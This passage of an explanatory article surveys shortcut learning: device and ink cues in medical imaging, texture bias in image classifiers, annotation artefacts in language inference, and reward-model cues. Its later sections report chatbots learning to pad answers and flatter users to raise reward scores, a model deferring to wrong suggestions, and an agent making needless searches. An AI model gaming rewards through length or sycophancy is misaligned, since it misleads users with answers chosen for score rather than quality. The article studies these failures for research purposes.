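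The network's use of drains may not explain the whole gap. Collapsed lungs without drains might also be harder to see or have less reliable labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a hip fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and no shortcut is needed to explain that difference.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds some support for the shortcut. Earlier researchers had found that networks did not detect collapsed lungs equally well in men and women, who also had drains at different rates. When the 2024 study balanced the test data by the presence of drains, the difference in detection between the sexes was no longer statistically significant. The paper concludes that the drain shortcut causes a large part of that difference. However, balancing the drains could also balance the difficulty of the cases. Digitally removing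 the drain from an X-ray, and changing nothing else, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Whatever the cause, the network did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed it because the condition can kill. A treated pneumothorax is usually harmless, but the average score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

External testing may not expose this failure, because doctors at other hospitals use chest drains too. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model relying on common medical practice might generalise well and still have little clinical value. Their example was a model that misses a collapsed lung in the emergency department because the patient does not yet have a chest drain.

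The old labels in the NIH collection still cause problems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some X-rays labelled positive were taken after treatment, and therefore repeats its main test on another collection, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

Medical devices may affect newer detection software in a similar way, though the evidence is slight. In 2026, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* compared human readers with software on X-rays showing lung opacities, areas that look abnormally white. The software, tuned to miss as few cases as possible, found 100.0% of the opacities in patients with medical devices and 96.7% in other patients. Human readers working without the software did worse when patients had devices, finding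 78.4% of the opacities compared with 90.2% in other patients. The software's results would make sense if it treated a device as a sign of illness, but a difference of 3.3 points could easily have another cause.

### Ink and rulers beside skin lesions

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before they remove it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler of the University of Heidelberg and her colleagues tested how this ink affected a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly increased the number of harmless moles it classified as melanomas, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

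Winkler, Sies, Fink and colleagues later did a similar experiment with scale bars, the printed rulers that show a lesion's size. They superimposed different bars on images of skin lesions. The bars did not significantly change the share of melanomas that the network detected, but four of them cut its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly classified as harmless, to between 0% and 43.9%.

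Two of the bars also significantly lowered the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is barely better than guessing. With the others, the network could apparently still rank the lesions fairly well, but the scores of harmless ones had moved above the threshold for melanoma. If every image had the same bar, a clinic could correct for that by raising the threshold, but this would be much harder with a mixture of images from different cameras.

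The best-known ruler example concerns a skin-cancer classifier that Stanford researchers published in 2017. In 2018, several of them reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues) that the algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Malignant lesions in their data had more often been photographed with one. The researchers knew the system well, but their observation is weaker evidence than Winkler's experiments, which added the marks deliberately.

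### Whether a doctor's mark is a fair clue

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen objects to citing ink and rulers as examples of dataset bias. A dermatologist measures or marks a lesion because it looks worrying, so the presence of a ruler or ink provides real information about the patient, and a model that uses it may be more accurate.

This is statistically correct. The usual reply is that the mark will be missing for the patients who most need the model, those whose disease no doctor has yet suspected or treated. Which argument applies depends on when the mark appears and what the user already knows.

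| Use of the model | Does the mark help? |
|---|---|
| Searching an archive for past cases of collapsed lung | Yes, because a drain helps to identify patients with that diagnosis |
| Putting a clinic's marked and unmarked lesions in order of urgency | Probably, as long as its doctors keep marking lesions for the same reasons |
| Giving a second opinion to the dermatologist who made the mark | No, because the dermatologist already knows about the suspicion |
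| Checking an emergency patient for a collapsed lung | No, because treatment has not begun |
| Checking a mole that no doctor has examined | No, because nobody has had a reason to mark it |

In the emergency department, the absence of a drain can mislead a model. Suppose that 80% of the training patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, as in Oakden-Rayner's test set, and that 5% of the other patients have one for some other reason. In the training data, the absence of a drain then multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. No new patient has a drain, so its absence should not change the odds. A model that applies the old factor will underestimate the odds for each of them by almost a factor of five.

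The second opinion fails in a different way, because the dermatologist counts the same evidence twice. Suppose that one in ten of the moles a clinic examines is a melanoma, or odds of 1 to 9. A dermatologist's suspicion multiplies the odds by five, and independent evidence in the photograph doubles them. The correct odds are 1/9 × 5 × 2 = 10/9, or a probability of 53%. A model that makes good use of the ink will give roughly this answer. If the dermatologist treats that answer as an independent opinion and multiplies by five again for their own suspicion, the odds become 50/9, or a probability of 85%.

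Branwen's argument also assumes that the mark still predicts what it predicted in the training data. If a clinic starts to photograph every mole with a ruler, the ruler no longer indicates suspicion, and the model's false alarms will rise. The superimposed scale bars had the same effect, because the researchers chose them without regard to how dangerous a lesion looked.

What an ink mark predicts also depends on which patients are in the data. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept photographs with surgical markings. Its researchers thought the markings were probably less of a problem than in Winkler's study, since all their lesions needed removal and none was benign. They still saw a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often. If so, the ink could help a model guess which melanomas were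 invasive, rather than distinguish melanomas from harmless moles.

For a model that advises doctors, it generally seems better to leave the marks out of the image and record the doctor's suspicion separately. The clinic can then use the suspicion when it is available, without the model treating an unmarked mole as one a doctor has examined and dismissed. This would somewhat reduce accuracy on test images that contain marks. There would be little reason to accept that loss in a model used for searching an archive.

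The same reasoning applies to cues that nobody added to the image. DeGrave gives the example of a model that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. He says that this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that a doctor would expect the model to base its answer on signs of disease in the image. A doctor who has already allowed for the patient's age would count it twice by also relying on the model's answer.

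## Texture and shape in image classifiers

An elephant's wrinkled grey skin is part of the animal, whereas the forest behind a waterbird and the ruler beside a mole are separate from the object being classified. The skin can still be a shortcut, because a classifier that relies on it can fail on a line drawing or bronze statue that has an elephant's shape without its skin.

BagNets, networks that examine an image only in small patches, did surprisingly well on ImageNet. With patches 9 pixels wide, far too small to show an animal's outline, a BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This was one of the results that didn't fit the common assumption, held until about 2018, that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

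### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) put texture and shape in conflict. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and elephant. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was often many of the objects together, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

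They then used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. Each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category appeared five times. The 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category did not count towards the result.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers gave the networks the same images and translated their 1,000 ImageNet classes into the 16 categories. For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" counted as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer, and any other answer was ignored:

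shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape share | Texture share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) repeated the test with their own ResNet-50, whose output matched the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%. The shape share is therefore 11.7/60.1 = 19.5%, which excludes the 39.9% of images where the output matched neither.

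### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet was responsible. If textures are enough to classify its photographs, training does little to make a network learn anything else. They built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The texture no longer indicates the class, but most of the shape survives. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained and tested on these images, scored only 10.0%, which confirms that small patches were no longer much use for classification.

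A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape share of 81%, up from 22%. The researchers used different style-transfer algorithms for the training and test images, so the network had not just learned one algorithm's quirks.

The paper's full title adds that increasing shape bias "improves accuracy and robustness". The results are more mixed than that:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
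|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

(The detection score comes from another collection of photographs, and the corruption error summarises 15 kinds of damage to an image, such as noise, blur and snow.)

The network with the 81% shape share is in the second row. It lost 16 points of ordinary accuracy and did not improve overall on the other two measures, since it performed better with noise but worse with blur. The improvements came from training on both collections, and greater variety in the training images could explain them as well as a preference for shape could.

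Other researchers have since proposed many remedies for texture bias. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) compared a range of them using significance tests and found that some did not significantly reduce the bias.

### Cropping, distortion and the training objective

Hermann and colleagues first checked whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. Their cleanest test used large letters drawn with small copies of another letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" were both letters and differed only in size. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as networks trained to name the small one. The preference for texture therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from an inability to learn shapes.

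Image classifiers rely on texture partly because developers usually train them on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop of an elephant's flank, for example, contains the skin but not the outline. Training ResNet-50 on centred crops instead raised its shape share from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Distorting the training images had a larger effect. Each row of the next table adds one change to those above it. The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of hand-drawn pictures of the ImageNet classes.

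| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape share | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent distortion | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

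The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match differently distorted copies of the same image, gave a shape share of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But when Hermann and colleagues added SimCLR's distortions to ordinary training, the share rose to 40.4%, so the distortions probably account for most of SimCLR's advantage. Another method that uses no labels lowered the share to 14.4%.

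Even the texture-biased networks contained a good deal of information about shape. A simple classifier applied to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 identified the shape in 66.2% of conflict images, while the network's own output matched the shape in fewer than 20%.

### Large models and image generators

The largest models score much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape share of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer (a network that relates patches across an image to one another) trained on about 4 billion images. ViT-22B had more parameters and more training data than ordinary networks, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

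Smaller models can also have a high shape share. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) describes classifiers made from text-to-image models. Imagen had a shape share of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, although all three were smaller than ViT-22B and were trained on less data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also found that generative models tend to favor shape, but that this varies widely between objects.

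In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.5 million photographs. They imitated the development of human eyesight by starting with blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless images and gradually making them clearer. Their most shape-biased version reached a shape share of 90%, compared with 34% after standard training. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the standard model on ordinary photographs (65.0% compared with 63.0%). Contrast mattered most. Reducing contrast alone early in training raised the shape share to 73%, while blur alone raised it only to 41%.

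### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They make three objections to the cue-conflict images and procedure:

- The transferred "textures" also contain colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives a CNN more evidence for the texture category.
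- The people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) independently supports the second objection. It reports that erasing background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised images did, although the objects' shapes had not changed.

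Burgert and colleagues tested what happens when one feature is missing, instead of making features compete. They used 800 ordinary photographs in the same 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3×3 grid for the overall outline and a 6×6 grid for local shape. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the models and the people kept.

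| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Loss of local shape hurt the standard ResNet-50's performance far more than loss of texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, but that modern training reduces this reliance.

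This result contradicts the cue-conflict result less directly than the two titles suggest. The cue-conflict test measures which feature determines the class when texture and shape disagree, whereas this one measures whether the network can still classify images without texture. For example, a network might give a class 3 points if the texture matches and 2 points if the shape matches, then pick the class with the most points. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 to 2, so the network's texture share is 100%. For an ordinary cat with its fur smoothed away, "cat" still wins by 2 to 0, so the network loses no accuracy.

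The second test also has problems. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left only about 18% of the shape, so part of the difference between the two columns may come from removing more shape than texture. The researchers acknowledge that shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. In a further experiment, they suppressed two features at once, and networks did better with only shape left than with only texture left, which supports their conclusion.

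However, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed, while people lost about 2%. This result is consistent with the claim that such networks depend on texture more than people do, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that they recognise objects mainly by texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the shape share, being a ratio, does not show how much a model recognises. A model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same share as one that names 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which textures the cue-conflict images contained.

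Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images, using categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, or a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. It scores a model by how high the correct class ranks among all its classes. On this test ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But no image in the test sets shape against texture, and the researchers selected categories that models could recognise, so the near-neutral score partly reflects their choice of images.

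Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the answers to a few categories, but the networks favored texture even more without that restriction. On the cue-conflict images, the average CNN named 20% of shapes and 30% of textures with restricted answers, and 4% and 21% when all classes were allowed. That lowers the shape share from about 40% to 16%.

### Vision-language models

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the cue-conflict images to vision-language models. When the models chose from a list of the 16 categories, their shape shares ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Many of them used the same CLIP model to process images, and its shape share was roughly 60%. Most of the vision-language models scored higher than that, but all scored well below people.

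Changing the wording of the prompt also moved one model's shape share between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of people to ignore shape and go by texture, the human shape share fell from 96% to about 70%.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now several generations old. In 2025 Lu and colleagues found that their own small network had a higher shape share than any of the vision-language models they tested. In 2026 Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which, like other CLIP models, isn't conversational. Only one showed a statistically significant preference for shape on the cue-conflict images, but all three did on the new test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that guiding the training of small image networks with language shifted them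 towards shape.

A model that prefers shape may still fail to recognize a large shape made of unrelated parts. Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of scenes whose contents are arranged to form the outline of another object. GPT-4o identified 15.2% of these outlines and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, although the prompt told them to look for a hidden shape. Lu and colleagues' most shape-biased network identified 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images, the kind of training that had produced the 81% shape share, identified only 14.3%.

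### Statues, drawings and painted vehicles

A cat with elephant skin is not a legitimate input for an ordinary classifier, and "elephant" is not clearly a wrong answer. The cue-conflict test therefore lacks the well-defined right answer that Geirhos and his co-authors later asked for. It shows whether a classifier relies more on texture or shape, but not how often that reliance causes mistakes on things people really photograph or draw, which a developer needs to know.

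Drawings provide the most direct evidence that image classifiers rely on texture. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly but only 22.4% of sketches. Missing texture is probably not the only reason for the drop, because sketches also lack colour and shading, and people simplify what they draw.

The shape share is a poor guide to accuracy on these drawings. Colour distortion alone raised sketch accuracy by 5.7 points without lowering accuracy on photographs, while the shape share rose only to 25.8%. The remaining changes raised the share to 62.2%, but they added just 2.4 points on sketches and lowered accuracy on photographs by 5.8 points. A developer who wanted a classifier for drawings would do better to measure its accuracy on drawings than its shape share.

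Bad weather also disturbs texture without changing what an object is. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, training on both ordinary and stylised photographs lowered the error score for simulated snow from 77.8 to 68.0, and for fog from 66.1 to 64.7. It isn't clear that a preference for shape caused these improvements, since Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which stylised training could improve robustness independently of shape bias.

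Statues, toys and painted vehicles pose a different problem from drawings because they have a texture, which may be typical of some other object. A delivery van covered with a giant photograph of oranges is close to a real-world cue-conflict image, though unlike the cat it has a correct label. The imaginary network with the 3-to-2 scoring would classify a plain outline of a van correctly but label the decorated van an orange. The suppression test would not reveal that mistake, but scoring photographs of decorated vans separately from ordinary ones would.

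Texture can also be the intended feature. Many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, some of which have similar shapes and differ mainly in their coats. When Burgert and colleagues tested networks trained on aerial and satellite images, suppressing texture hurt performance much more than it did with everyday photographs, presumably because a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline. Training such a network to ignore texture would remove much of the information it needs to classify images.

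## Language models: negation words, word overlap and answer length

Individual words can act as cues in text, much as backgrounds do in images. Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference, where a model is given a premise and then a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

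Researchers built two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by giving online workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypotheses were that at least three people are on the dock (entailment), that she is selling the sticks to support her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for any of the sticks (contradiction).

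### Labels without the premise

The intended feature is the relationship between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not help a model predict the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to predict the label from only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly and 53.9% of those in MultiNLI's main test set, while always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

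The workers found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. For a contradiction they often negated the premise, so words such as "never", "no" and "nobody" became signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" also became a sign, because it contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. For an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral sentence they often added a purpose or a reason. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. Some may come from the instructions, whose sample answers for a picture of two dogs in a field included the general phrase "animals outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick".

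Some of these cues had no exceptions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". But such a hypothesis can follow from its premise, as "Nobody is in the pool" follows from "The pool is empty".

Negation explains only part of the classifier's success. None of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in MultiNLI appears in more than 7.6% of the contradictions. The classifier must have combined many weak cues, which makes the problem harder to fix than one caused by a single watermark or metal token.

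Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models that read both sentences. The best got 86.5% of SNLI right. It scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model relied on artefacts, although the second set may also contain harder sentences. It still scored far above chance on that set, so it had also learned something about inference.

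Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem, because if the developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of entailment or neutrality instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the artefacts across the labels.

### Entailed sentences with a negation word

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The smallest group, entailed hypotheses with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.74%. A model that got all of them wrong could still have an average accuracy above 99%.

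After ordinary training on these examples, BERT, a standard language model of the time, had an average test accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%. As with Waterbirds, the model had fitted the training data almost perfectly, with 99.9% accuracy even on the worst group. Stopping after three passes through the data made little difference (82.8% and 66.0%). Group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss, raised worst-group test accuracy to 77.7%.

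The gap of 17 points is much smaller than the 37 points on Waterbirds, and the accuracy of 65.7% is well above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. A negation word therefore misled BERT less often than a forest background misled the bird classifiers. The groups are rather crude, because Sagawa and colleagues counted only "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as negation words. By their rule, the sentence about the woman who is not taking money has no negation.

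### HANS and word overlap

Workers also wrote entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but in 0.2% of the other examples. If the three labels were equally common, about 96% of hypotheses made entirely of words from the premise would be entailments.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether models use this cue. Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and two possible hypotheses:

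- "The actor paid the doctor." All of its words are in the premise, and it follows.
- "The doctor paid the actor." All of its words are in the premise, but it does not follow.

A rule that checks only for shared words must give both hypotheses the same answer. If that answer is "entailment", the rule gets the first right and the second wrong. To get both right, a model has to work out who paid whom.

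HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, which the researchers generated from 30 templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model can't succeed by picking the more plausible sentence. Three kinds of overlap appear in equal numbers, and BERT, trained on MultiNLI, had these scores:

| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Example where it does not follow | BERT when it follows | BERT when it does not |
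|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a different arrangement | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, where random guessing would score 50%, it answered "entailment" almost every time. It got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Three older models did even worse overall on the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

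Some of the sentences are hard for people too. Online workers got 76% of a sample right and three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not making the same mistake as BERT.

Training on MultiNLI does little to correct a model that relies on the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly with a second shortcut, treating a dropped negation as a contradiction. Of the 392,702 training examples, that leaves 128 that contradict the overlap rule and don't fit the second shortcut.

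When the researchers added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of the test, and its accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. Part of this gain came from learning the templates used to build the examples. In another run, the researchers left out passive premises that entail their hypothesis but kept passive premises that don't. BERT then scored 0% on the omitted kind, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut, that a hypothesis never follows from a passive premise.

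### Newer models on the same task

BERT is now history, but fine-tuning a newer model on MultiNLI can still produce the old failure. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two small models from 2024 on part of the dataset:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, hypothesis follows | HANS, hypothesis does not follow |
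|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 84% | 97% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

Both newer models did much better than BERT but still scored below 50% in the last column. Stating the intended principle in every training prompt hardly helped, with scores of 42.3% and 43.4%.

Larger models tend to do better on HANS, but not always. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports scores between 61.2% and 78.9% for eight larger models under ordinary training. The best was T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B is bigger but averaged 69.6% in Gao's experiment, perhaps because it had less task data. Results also vary by chance between runs of the same experiment. *UNMASK* repeated the BERT experiment three times and found an average accuracy of 9.5% on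 rearranged words, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs.

People now mostly use large language models without fine-tuning them on a dataset like MultiNLI, so they have less opportunity to learn its particular artefacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted all the nouns from both sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

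share kept = (accuracy without nouns − 1/3) / (accuracy on intact sentences − 1/3)

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on intact MultiNLI sentences. With the nouns removed, it kept 70% of its advantage over chance, which means it still got about 72% right, after a correction for the models' tendency to give the same answer to most damaged inputs. It kept only 19% on ANLI, a dataset of hypotheses written specifically to fool strong models. The other models that answered without reasoning first showed the same contrast. Grok 4.7, which does reason first, kept similar shares on both datasets, 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

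The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which has been online for years. To check, the researchers made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some with instructions to avoid its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels.

| | MultiNLI style | Without the known cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact sentences | 98–100% | 93–98% |
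| Share kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Share kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples when the nouns were missing. When words like "not" and "never" were removed, leaving only nouns and verbs, the order reversed in all seven models tested. None of the models had seen these sentences before, so this is good evidence that they can use the old cues.

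This result is much weaker evidence that the models use the cues on ordinary sentences. When the nouns are missing, a cue may be the only information left, and a sensible person would guess from it too. The models did nearly as well on intact sentences without the cues as with them, so they do not need the cues to do well there. A harder test would use intact sentences in which the cue points to the wrong answer, as HANS does, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not run one.

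Datasets written by language models can contain the same artefacts as those written by crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test hypotheses and 88% of those that GPT-4 had written for the same task. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained artefacts similar to the crowd workers', but more consistently.

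Some developers now check for this before they release a benchmark. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that language models shown only the hypothesis scored 21–29% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. This was below the random baseline of 33.3%, which suggests that the dataset has few artefacts the models already recognise. Finding patterns peculiar to the new dataset would require training a classifier on its hypotheses, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI.

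### Reward models

Shortcuts also matter in the training of chatbots, where the label is a person's preference. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists several cues that a reward model can use in place of quality, including length, an agreeable tone and agreement with the user. Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, could work the same way.

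Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70% of pairs, because careful answers tend to be longer. A reward model that ignores content and scores the longer answer 0.85 points higher will predict a 70% preference for it. Its average loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores every answer the same. Ordinary training therefore favours a bonus for length, at least until the model learns a better way to predict preferences.

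This shortcut can do more damage than one in an image classifier, because a chatbot in training changes its answers to raise its score, while photographers don't change their pictures to suit a classifier. If padding raises the score, the chatbot will learn to pad. Long, poor answers may then become common in its output even if they were rare in the preference data. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, which limits the change but does not remove the incentive to pad.

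Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, starts by measuring the suspected cues in each answer. A word count is enough for length, while another language model can judge tone or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). PRISM then changes the reward model's training in two ways:

- It demands a larger difference in score when the two answers are alike in length, tone and so on. The model has to find some other reason to prefer one of them.
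- It adds a penalty equal to the square of the correlation between the score and each cue. A correlation of 0.5 with length costs 0.25 times a chosen weight, and a correlation of zero costs nothing.

They report that PRISM made reward models more accurate on preference data unlike the training data, and made the resulting chatbots less dependent on the shortcuts. The developer still has to name the cues in advance, and if better answers really are longer, the second change penalises a reward model for scoring them correctly.

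Gao and colleagues measured how strongly a language model trained on correct answers, instead of human preferences, can learn to agree with a suggestion. They gave Llama 3.1 8B invented medical cases with five possible diagnoses. Some cases included an early suggestion of a diagnosis, with no evidence for it, and in training the suggestion was right 70% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model diagnosed 65.8% of new cases correctly when there was no suggestion, but only 37.0% when the researchers added a wrong suggestion to the same cases.

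Relying on the suggestion was reasonable given the training data, where the suggestion was right more often than the model was on its own. The test included only wrong suggestions, so the 37.0% accuracy applies to a rare combination and doesn't estimate everyday performance. The low accuracy still matters because a user who asks for a second opinion needs it most when the first is wrong.

Shortcuts can also affect what a model does before it answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that could search the web or run code. It was trained to answer factual questions and solve maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The researchers added a meaningless label resembling a web index number to some of the factual questions in training. When the same label appeared in maths problems, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2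 on another. When code-like labels were added to maths problems in training instead, the use of code on factual questions rose by at most 3.8 points, even though the imbalance in the training data was identical. The strength of a correlation therefore doesn't by itself predict whether a model will exploit it.

### Confident false answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating something plausible but false. Many detection methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as different answers when the same question is repeated. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, show that a spurious correlation can remove those signs.

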